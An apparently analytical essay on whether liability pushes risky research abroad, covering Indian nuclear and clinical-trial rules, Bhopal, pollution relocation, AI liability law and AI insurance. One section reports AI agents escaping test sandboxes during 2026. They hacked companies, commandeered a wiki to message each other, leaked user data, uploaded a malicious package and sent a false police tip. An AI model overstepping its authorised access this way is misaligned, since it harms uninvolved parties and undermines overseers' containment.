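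Russia's state company Rosatom kept building in India, starting two more reactors at Kudankulam, in the south, in 2017 and another two in 2021. Work may have moved from private firms to Russia because a state can carry an uninsurable risk, but Areva also belonged mostly to a state. Russia also already had a site and had agreed in 2008, before the Act, to supply more reactors. The four new reactors will provide about 4 gigawatts, a tenth of what India had planned, so Russia didn't take over most of the missing construction. There is also no evidence that the Russian reactors are more dangerous than the American or French ones would have been.

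The Western firms also had problems besides liability. The Fukushima disaster came about six months after the Act became law, Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and Areva needed a state rescue. *SHANTI Act*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls the suppliers' exposure to liability a key factor in their reluctance. That seems right, but nobody can tell how many reactors they would have built without that exposure.

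India relaxed its nuclear liability rules in December 2025, when a new law replaced the 2010 Act and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). Operators can no longer recover money from a supplier merely because its equipment was defective, though they can still write such a right into the contract (PRS Legislative Research, *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025*). The cap on what an operator owes now depends on the reactor's size and ranges from about $11 million to $340 million, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq. The government can also exempt facilities whose risk it considers insignificant, and another Mondaq commentary suggests this could help experimental research.

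Ramana and Raju (2025), who criticize protecting suppliers from liability, reasonably asked why people living beside Westinghouse's reactors should risk their lives if the company would not risk its money on the reactors' safety. A supplier may refuse liability because the law is uncertain, not only because its reactors are dangerous, but after the reform suppliers have less reason to look for defects. Even if Western firms now return, that won't prove liability had kept them away, because the same law also let private companies own and run plants.

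### Payments to injured trial volunteers

India's rule of January 30, 2013 on clinical trials went further than strict liability, because it didn't always require proof of causation. Barnes, Flaherty and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Clinical Trials in India* that sponsors had to provide free medical care, "as long as required", for any injury during a trial, even if the trial didn't cause it. For example, a volunteer who broke a leg in a traffic accident during a trial could qualify.

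Sponsors also owed money for injuries related to the trial, which the rule defined very broadly to include harm from a drug's failure to work and from the use of a placebo. Singh (2013), in *India's regulatory reforms on compensation for clinical trial injuries and deaths*, objected that researchers run a trial because they don't know whether the drug works. If a cancer patient received an ineffective drug and died of the cancer, the sponsor could have to pay.

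Approvals fell sharply that year, but they had fallen before:

| Year | Applications | Trials approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 492 | 488 |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 |
| 2012 | 480 | 253 |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 |
| 2014 | 230 | 198 |
| 2016 | – | 129 |
| 2017 | – | 213 |
| 2018 | – | 196 |
| 2025 | – | 284 |

Health ministers gave most of these figures to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in *Clinical Trials* (2012) and in answers of February 2014, March 2015 and June 2019. The last figure comes from *Over 9,000 Serious Adverse Events Reported in India Clinical Trials* (Roy, 2026). Other counts differ. The Hindu, for instance, reported only 17 approvals in 2013.

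The largest fall, from 529 approvals to 283, came two years before the rule. *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* (Sariola, Jeffery and colleagues, 2018) attributes the early decline to public criticism of trials and the economic recession. The criticism had grown after seven girls died during a study of human papillomavirus vaccines, although investigators found no sign that the vaccines had killed them.

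Approvals also seem to have nearly stopped just before the rule. The regulator had approved 244 trials by the end of October 2012 and 253 by the end of the year. If ministers counted the same way both times, the regulator approved only nine trials in November and December, while sponsors filed 90 applications.

Then, on January 3, 2013, the Supreme Court ordered the health ministry's top official to supervise trials, and in September it stopped trials of new drugs until the government had a system for monitoring them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical research* reported in 2015 that 162 approved trials had gone on hold and that each new trial needed approval from three committees. From November 2013, researchers also had to film volunteers giving their consent.

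Comparing applications with approvals gives a rough idea of how much of the fall came from sponsors. Approvals equalled 53% of applications in 2012 and 35% in 2013. If only applications had fallen, and the ratio had stayed at its 2012 level, the regulator would have approved about 109 trials in 2013. If only the ratio had fallen, and sponsors had applied for as many trials as in 2012, it would have approved about 169. The drop in applications therefore reduced approvals more than the drop in the ratio did. But sponsors may have applied less because they expected delays, not because they feared having to pay.

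The best evidence that compensation itself mattered comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Koul (2013), in *NIH suspension will not affect us claims health minister*, reports that by August 2013 the NIH had stopped enrolling volunteers in 35 trials in India and was particularly concerned about the compensation provision. The Supreme Court had not yet halted new trials. The NIH told FierceBiotech that some studies were postponed and that it hoped for clarification from the Indian government.

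Sponsors probably feared the rule's vagueness more than the likely payments. From 2021 to 2025, when a narrower rule was in force, sponsors paid about 212 million rupees in compensation and the regulator approved 1,233 trials. That is roughly $2,000 per approved trial, not counting medical care.

### Where the trials went

Several companies said they had moved trials out of India. Madonna's *Biocon forced to move clinical trials out of India* reports that the drug company Biocon shifted projects to the United States and Europe, where trials cost 10 to 20 times as much as in India, according to an industry official. Two Indian firms that run trials for others, Veeda and Lambda, moved trials to Malaysia, Thailand and other Asian countries. A consultant told The Pharmaceutical Journal that China had become the new hub.

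These reports show that trials could move, even at great expense, but they don't show that liability was the reason. Two weeks after the new rule, the vice chairperson of the drug company Piramal told Reuters that approval took six to eight months in India and 28 days in Europe or Canada. She also blamed the Supreme Court case for the company's search for sites abroad (CHEManager, *Slow Approvals Put India's Drug Trials Industry at Risk*, 2013).

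Nobody has matched the trials India lost to new trials elsewhere. Worldwide totals wouldn't reveal such a shift, because India hosted only about 1.4% of the world's trials in 2015. Some sponsors waited, and *Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, attributes the fall mainly to sponsors who wanted clearer rules before they went ahead.

*The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)*, a multinational trial, tested a pill that combines several heart drugs. Five of its 22 Indian sites closed after the rules changed. Recruitment in India fell by 72%, from 375 people in the first half of 2013 to 106 in the first half of 2015. In the Philippines, the second-largest source of volunteers, it never fell by more than 32%. This suggests that something specific to India reduced recruitment. But recruitment there peaked in the six months after the compensation rule took effect, so later measures such as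 the filming of consent may have reduced it more. Because recruitment also declined in the Philippines, the missing Indian volunteers were not replaced there.

Biocon's projects went to countries with strict regulators and well-established courts, so the move could have made them less dangerous. In that case $\rho$, the hazard of moved work relative to its hazard before the move, would be below one. Trials that went to countries with looser rules could have become more dangerous. None of these sources compares injuries per volunteer in India with those in the countries the trials went to.

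The government later relaxed its rules. From December 2014, sponsors no longer had to provide medical care once it was established that the trial hadn't caused the injury. They owed compensation for a failed drug or a placebo only if they had withheld standard treatment that was available. *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016) reports that in 2015 the government limited filming to vulnerable volunteers in trials of new compounds. Roy Chaudhury had led the committee that recommended many of the changes.

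Approvals rebounded in 2014, before most of this, because the regulator was clearing old applications. New applications hardly grew that year. The more lasting recovery came after the revisions, though approvals in 2025 were still about half the 2010 peak. The government eased the compensation and consent rules within months of each other and also sped up approvals, so we can't tell from the recovery how much liability alone mattered either.

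The threat of relocation continued to shape the law. The health minister told the Lok Sabha (2018) that the World Health Organization had warned that year that sponsors might go elsewhere because of provisions in new draft rules. One provision would have made sponsors pay 60% of the compensation at once and let the volunteer keep it even if the trial was later found not to be to blame. The final rules dropped it, according to *Post-Submission Update* (2019).

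### Bhopal and the parent company

A company that works abroad may owe less than it would at home even if the foreign law is strict. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which the American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares.

The Indian government sued Union Carbide in New York, where damages were likely to be much higher. In 1986 a federal judge dismissed the case under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court decline a dispute that a foreign court is better placed to hear. The victims, most of the witnesses and most of the records were in India. The judge made Union Carbide accept the authority of Indian courts, so the company still faced liability there. India then claimed $3.3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989.

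Indian law was strict on paper. In December 1986, in a case about a gas leak other than the one at Bhopal, the Supreme Court of India adopted a form of strict liability with no exceptions, under which larger companies would pay more. But no court reached a final judgment on what Union Carbide owed for Bhopal. When residents later sued in New York over polluted groundwater, American judges ruled that the evidence pointed to the Indian subsidiary rather than its parent.

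The settlement was about a seventh of what India had claimed, though the claim was a bargaining position as well as an estimate of the harm. Suppose a company expects to pay for only a seventh of the harm it causes abroad. In the earlier example, a $0.3 million precaution saves a fully liable firm $0.5 million in expected damages. Abroad, the same precaution would save only about $0.07 million, so the firm would take it at home and skip it overseas.

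The Union Carbide case shows how liability can weaken when work is abroad, whatever the reason for putting it there. It doesn't show that the company went to India to avoid American courts. Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia, and the Indian government wanted pesticides made domestically.

### Do strict rules send factories abroad?

Economists have studied this question more closely for environmental regulation. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that tighter air-pollution rules led the regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The firms did not particularly favour developing countries, so most were probably not looking for the weakest rules.

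Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, measured health effects as well as the movement of work. The United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009. Lead levels dropped near American plants that recycled car batteries, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and Mexican recyclers increased production. Babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants then had worse health than babies born slightly farther away. This is the clearest case of leakage between countries, although it doesn't show whether the harm in Mexico exceeded the benefit in the United States.

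Relocation on that scale does not seem typical. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, found that most of the fall in American factory emissions between 1990 and 2008 came from making the same products more cleanly, rather than from making less or switching to cleaner goods. Used batteries are easy to ship, and recycling them causes much of the battery business's pollution, whereas many other industries have more to lose by moving.

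All three studies concern regulation rather than liability. A factory has to pay for a filter this year, but it may never face a lawsuit, so a liability rule with the same expected cost could have a weaker effect. The effect could also be stronger if nobody can put a limit on the damages, as with India's nuclear suppliers.

### Where the work is done and where the harm occurs

India's trial rule applied to work done in India. A sponsor could avoid it by recruiting volunteers in Malaysia and still apply to sell the drug in India, although regulators usually wanted a small local trial as well. Trials could move because many countries have the necessary doctors and patients, and because results from one country are useful in others. Laboratory research can move even more easily if it needs neither patients nor unusual equipment.

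India could instead have tied the duty to sales by refusing to approve a drug unless its maker had compensated injured volunteers, wherever the trial took place. A maker that moved its trial to Malaysia would then still have had to pay compensation, unless it gave up the Indian market.

India's nuclear liability rule covered equipment supplied to plants in India, so Westinghouse could not avoid it by building components in another country. It could only decline to sell. The risk of a rule tied to sales is therefore that firms withhold products, rather than that they move the work abroad. Such a rule has more force in a large market than in a small one. It has little effect on research that leads to no sale, such as the pathogen experiments that US funding restrictions may have pushed abroad.

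For that research, a country could make anyone who harms its residents liable, wherever the work took place. A laboratory that moved abroad would then still be legally liable if a virus escaped and harmed those residents. But victims would need a court that accepted the case and assets they could seize, either in their own country or in one that would enforce the judgment. A foreign company with a large local business would have such assets, but a foreign state laboratory with none there could usually ignore the claim, and its own government would probably be immune.

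## How frontier AI developers have responded to liability so far

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, aren't tied to a location by patients or oilfields, and they can send their products across a border in seconds. If liability drives any research abroad, it could well be theirs. But courts have decided few claims against them, so most of the evidence comes from how they behave while the law is still uncertain.

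### The law in December 2026

American victims of an AI accident must rely mainly on negligence and product liability, which are mostly state law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who owes damages when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) does harm, or how careful its developer must be. The developer and the customer both shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other.

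Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If an agent deletes patient records while doing a clinic's accounts, the developer can't argue that the agent acted on its own. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that the clinic gave the agent too much access.

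The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from its importer or EU representative, so a company can't avoid the directive by moving its head office abroad.

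The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model online isn't liable under it, but a company that builds that model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property or the loss of data they don't use for work. A company therefore couldn't claim under the directive if an AI agent broke into its systems. The directive also normally wouldn't cover a model still in testing, because the model isn't on the market yet.

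A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have mattered more for research because it covered negligence-type claims, which don't depend on a sale. The directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault and causation easier to prove in those claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each member state's own law still governs these claims.

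### Models that broke out of their tests

Developers usually test a new model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. In 2026, models from all three leading American developers reached outside systems anyway. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes one case in which 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Australian government health portal.

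Anthropic disclosed four cases in which one of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that a Claude model also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code.

The known victims were therefore mostly companies and public bodies that had no part in the tests. LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, mentions no injuries and no compensation. The developers disclosed the incidents, although California's main AI safety law, SB 53, probably didn't require it in at least one case. The law requires a report only if an incident injures or kills someone, causes a catastrophe or materially increases the risk of one, and LawAI judged that the Hugging Face breach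 probably did none of these. Voluntary disclosure may not show unusual candour, though, because a developer can't rely on a victim to keep a break-in secret.

The break-ins during testing are a clear example of harm from research. Because nobody had bought the models, the victims would probably have to prove negligence. They would have one advantage over the families who sued EcoHealth Alliance, who lost partly because the non-profit had no control over the laboratory in Wuhan. An AI company runs its own tests, and after the first escape it would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one.

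Plaintiffs might still lose if their losses are purely financial. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence. English farmers who couldn't sell their healthy animals after the Pirbright leak similarly got nothing. A hacked company that had paid for an investigation but lost no property might face the same objection. Even if it won, the damages could be small compared with what a developer would lose by delaying a new model.

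### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for the industry to slow down, the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks told developers in a post to stop asking for an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which quotes the post, is unsympathetic to Sacks but also treats liability as a key issue.

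Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that in late September AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", but victims can't collect damages for breach of a moral commitment. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It didn't specify what would happen to developers that failed to do so.

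Lawyers doubt that existing law can do what the administration wants. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that nobody might be legally liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Negligence doesn't require intent, and Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told senators that state tort law was flexible enough to handle new situations. But under a negligence rule, the victim gets no compensation if the developer and the user were both careful. Ohm also recommended strict liability, which would compensate the victim even in that case. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would introduce it.

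The administration's reliance on lawsuits to keep AI safe also conflicts with its effort to override state AI laws, because most of those lawsuits would rest on state law. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House has since asked Congress to override the ones it considers cumbersome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An override drafted too broadly could remove some of the legal claims that Bessent is relying on.

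### More care, for several reasons

The largest precaution so far is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on November 30, 2026. The company will use the time to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, and it has let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

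In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, arguing that AI had advanced so fast since the summer that safety work needed time to catch up, and that commercial competition made the risks worse. His stated reasons did not include fear of lawsuits. Others saw commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the call might be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading developers.

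Regulators have given developers stronger reasons for care than the courts have. In June 2026 the federal government used its export-control powers to block everyone except US citizens from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. An order like that cuts off revenue at once, while a negligence case may take years and end in a settlement. Reputation also matters, including in hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in a practice once candidates told them about it.

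Liability could still have been a motive, but the delay would look much the same without it. Better evidence would be a developer that became more careful in a specific activity after a claim about that activity.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Authors had sued over books that the company downloaded from pirate libraries while developing its models. According to the judge's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons" and had started to buy and scan printed ones. It made that change before the authors sued. The threat of liability seems to have led the company to continue the same research by a more expensive but lawful method.

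Copyright owners, however, have advantages that the victims of dangerous research lack. They can often prove which books a developer copied, and American law lets them claim damages within a fixed range for each registered work without proving any loss. Half a million small claims added up to a large sum even for Anthropic. The case is good evidence that developers respond to liability when claims are likely and the damages are large, but it does little to show that today's negligence law has the same effect on a test that might harm strangers.

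### Passing the risk to others

Developers can also use contracts to decide who bears a loss. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use limited what it owed a consumer to $100 or a year's payments, whichever was greater. Business customers have more bargaining power, and AI companies commonly promise to cover copyright claims against them over a model's output. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that some of its indemnities have no cap. Developers have therefore passed on some of their own risk but also taken on some of their customers', probably because companies are more willing to buy a model if the developer covers such claims.

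A liability cap in a developer's contract with its customer doesn't limit claims by outsiders who never agreed to it, such as a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into. The contract can only settle whether the developer or the customer finally pays.

Anthropic's IPO filing also responds to the risk of being sued by shareholders, who can take action against a company that hid an important risk when it sold them shares. The filing's risk factors section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Disclosing these dangers protects Anthropic against lawsuits from its investors, but it does nothing to protect the people the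 dangers might hurt.

The filing also warns that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, and that more safety testing could affect the company's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Some insurers have begun to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies. Anthropic may therefore have to pay for more of its accidents itself. The $81 billion it raised by listing in November makes it better able to do so, but also a better target for lawsuits than the single-ship tanker companies, which kept few assets within victims' reach.

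### Lobbying over who should be liable

In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI suggested liability protections for companies working with the federal government, including freedom from state rules on the security of frontier models. By October 2026 it was telling reporters it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It is unclear from that statement whether OpenAI still wants protection from lawsuits.

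Anthropic's position has also changed. In 2024, during the debate over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, it asked legislators to rely less on enforcement before any harm occurs and more on making companies pay for actual catastrophes. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked to the press. Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

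Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state safety rules. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft preserved "the role of state common law on liability" and that its thresholds for regulated risks didn't free companies from paying for smaller harms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but still considers the draft unacceptable. Common law is the law that judges make, so Cimino's wording leaves it unclear whether a statute such as AB 316 would survive.

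Amodei was more explicit at the end of November, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that new regulation should not weaken tort liability, and that companies that comply with the regulation should still be liable for harm. He said companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also rejected the view that liability alone can ensure safety.

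This is an argument against a liability shield, but for negligence rather than strict liability. Shavell showed that negligence gives a careful company no financial reason to do less of the risky work. Dividing responsibility by fault would also leave customers to pay part of the damages. A negligence rule suits a company that already spends heavily on safety, since a careless rival would face more claims. Amodei may benefit from the position as well as believe in it.

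The lobbying suggests that developers expect liability to matter, since they would have little reason to negotiate over it if they thought courts would never make them pay. But a company can lobby against a future cost without changing any of its research.

### Did California drive developers away?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose violation hurt people or damaged property. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so developers couldn't avoid it by moving away.

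Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It carries fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives people harmed by a model no new right to damages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in California after it passed.

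This shows only that a modest disclosure law didn't make developers leave. Moving to another state also became less useful as New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The evidence doesn't disprove OpenAI's 2024 warning, because the rule OpenAI warned about was vetoed.

The laws that passed are also a biased sample of those proposed. CSIS found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while lighter ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. If legislators enact only rules that developers can tolerate, developers will rarely leave, even if stricter rules would drive them out. The warning that developers would leave may have helped produce this result, since a threat to relocate can weaken a law without anyone moving. India, for example, dropped part of its draft rules on clinical trials after hearing that sponsors might go elsewhere.

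### How easily could the work move?

Training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, but the researchers don't have to be near them, so a developer in San Francisco can rent a data centre in another state or country. That does little to reduce its liability, because victims can still sue the company where it has its offices and assets. To escape American courts, the company would have to move abroad with most of its property. It couldn't easily go to China, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips there.

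Staff can move more freely, because California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A team could therefore leave a large developer for a start-up with few assets. The start-up would need to raise billions of dollars to train a frontier model, which would give it something to lose, but only until it spent the money. If it rented its chips, it could own little besides the model by the time anyone sued, leaving little to pay victims.

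Less ambitious research is much easier to move. A small team can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it as an agent for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. Such a team would have fewer assets than a frontier developer and probably weaker security. If liability pushes dangerous AI research towards judgment-proof organisations, this kind of research will probably move first.

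The largest companies stay where they are because they need access to investors and customers. Anthropic raised its $81 billion on the American stock market. A developer that moved abroad but kept selling to Americans and Europeans would still face claims from them, as a drug company would if India tied compensation to sales. Westinghouse could refuse to sell reactors in India because it had other markets, but an AI company that gave up the United States and the EU would lose far more. DuPont stopped supplying implant makers because they bought almost nothing, whereas frontier models are most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

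A developer can also reduce its exposure without moving abroad, by keeping its most capable model in-house and using it for its own research. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI notes that the law doesn't specify what those summaries must contain. Without better reports, outsiders could think a company had held back a model when it was using it in-house.

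### Copying and Chinese models

Dangerous capabilities can also spread when nobody relocates. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. LawAI argues that if American companies paused and Chinese companies didn't, Chinese models would catch up and eventually overtake American ones. The risk would then come from China instead. But developers that copy American models would have less to copy during a pause, so their progress might slow as well, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

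Total risk also depends on whether a project would be more dangerous in China than in the United States, and there is little evidence on this. In September 2025 a US government evaluation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those models are now old, and the test measured how easily users could misuse them, not how safely the companies did research. The 2026 break-ins described above all involved models from American companies.

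Some American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models for work that domestic ones could do. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and described it as good, fast and cheap. He didn't cite liability as a reason, and at present it should discourage companies from switching. A company that runs a downloaded model usually gets no indemnity from the developer, whose licence typically disclaims all liability. If the model harms someone in California, AB 316 stops the company from blaming the model, and the company may be unable to make a developer overseas pay a share of the damages.

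Liability could still speed up the switch to Chinese models if it made American ones more expensive. Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for an American model and could run a Chinese one for $200,000, but switching would add $850,000 a year in legal risk and staff time. The business stays with the American model because the Chinese one is only $800,000 cheaper. If the American developer then raised its price by 10% to cover its own damages, the difference would rise to $900,000 and the business would switch. A rule that also made the business pay for any harm from the Chinese model would make switching more expensive and could prevent it.

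The government could instead restrict the Chinese models, an idea that divided the industry in July 2026. Techdirt reported that Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that build and run AI models, organised an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence attracted attention, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Anthropic said it didn't want a ban, but Techdirt argued that the limits Anthropic favoured would remove what makes open-weight models useful. Restrictions could reduce leakage to Chinese developers, but they would also protect American developers from their cheapest competitors.

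## Whether insurers can cover and police frontier AI

A poorly funded American team could cause a disaster and go bankrupt, and restricting Chinese models would do nothing about that. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, which worked for small oil producers in Texas. For AI, compulsory insurance requires an insurer willing to sell the cover, and it will make developers more careful only if that insurer can tell which developers are careful.

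### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most insurance policies don't mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives bad advice and a customer sues, the insurer may have to pay under a policy written before chatbots existed. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

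Some insurers have started to exclude AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a RAND study of the forms insurers file with US regulators. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. Its forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which would apply even to lawsuits by shareholders who say a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

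Other insurers sell explicit cover. Munich Re insures AI developers and businesses that use AI against losses caused by failures such as false or biased output. AXA XL covers firms that build their own AI applications if, for example, an attacker corrupts their training data. The largest standalone policies pay up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who describe the products as expensive and often narrow.

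A $50 million policy is enough for many businesses that use AI. Air Canada, for instance, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, a loss any insurer could afford. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect cover to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business. Allen (2026), writing for the think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more worried and wants government help to build a market in which insurance is "an accelerator, not a brake". But if cover encourages businesses to use more AI, it could also increase risky activity.

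Developers' liability for a catastrophe is much harder to insure. Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payout on any one claim. Trout reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced.

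### Policy limits and developers' assets

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a major incident at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest standalone AI policy would cover 5% of a $1 billion loss.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Largest standalone AI policies |
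| About $500 million | Point beyond which Trout expects insurers to stop offering catastrophe cover |
| $1 billion | Damage threshold in SB 53 |
| $2 billion | Approximate minimum cover in Trout's proposal for frontier developers |
| About $20 billion | Most insurance that Trout thinks any company can buy |
| $81 billion | Money Anthropic raised by listing its shares |

In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could well bankrupt most AI start-ups (except possibly Anthropic) but not Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's annual revenue was about $2 billion then and was running at about $47 billion by May 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested the company could be worth more than $1 trillion when it listed. Victims couldn't collect that value,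 though, because much of it would vanish after a catastrophe.

The richest developers can therefore pay for a $1 billion disaster without insurance, but a $1 trillion disaster would cost more than their own money and insurance could cover together. The main reason to require them to carry insurance is that an insurer might make them more careful.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance would make frontier AI safer, because insurers did little to improve cybersecurity when they had a similar chance. Companies didn't have to report most attacks and usually kept them quiet, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of ransomware claims, and doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

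Cyber insurers judged each client's security mainly by questionnaire, which showed whether a company used safeguards such as encryption but often not whether it had set them up properly. Insurers that inspected more closely risked losing clients to competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and companies that spent more on security often got no discount. Insurers also lacked good evidence on which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept findings about it confidential in case somebody sued.

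Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. If an attacker uses a model to write malware, the victim may never find out that a model was involved. Few insurers employ anyone who could audit a frontier model, and experts don't agree on which safeguards to require. Self-driving cars are an exception, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

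Insurers would learn little about catastrophes from the AI claims and incidents recorded so far. Hinton reports that in the databases RAND examined, 60% of lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or improper training, while 84% of public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. One defect could also produce claims from thousands of clients at once because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

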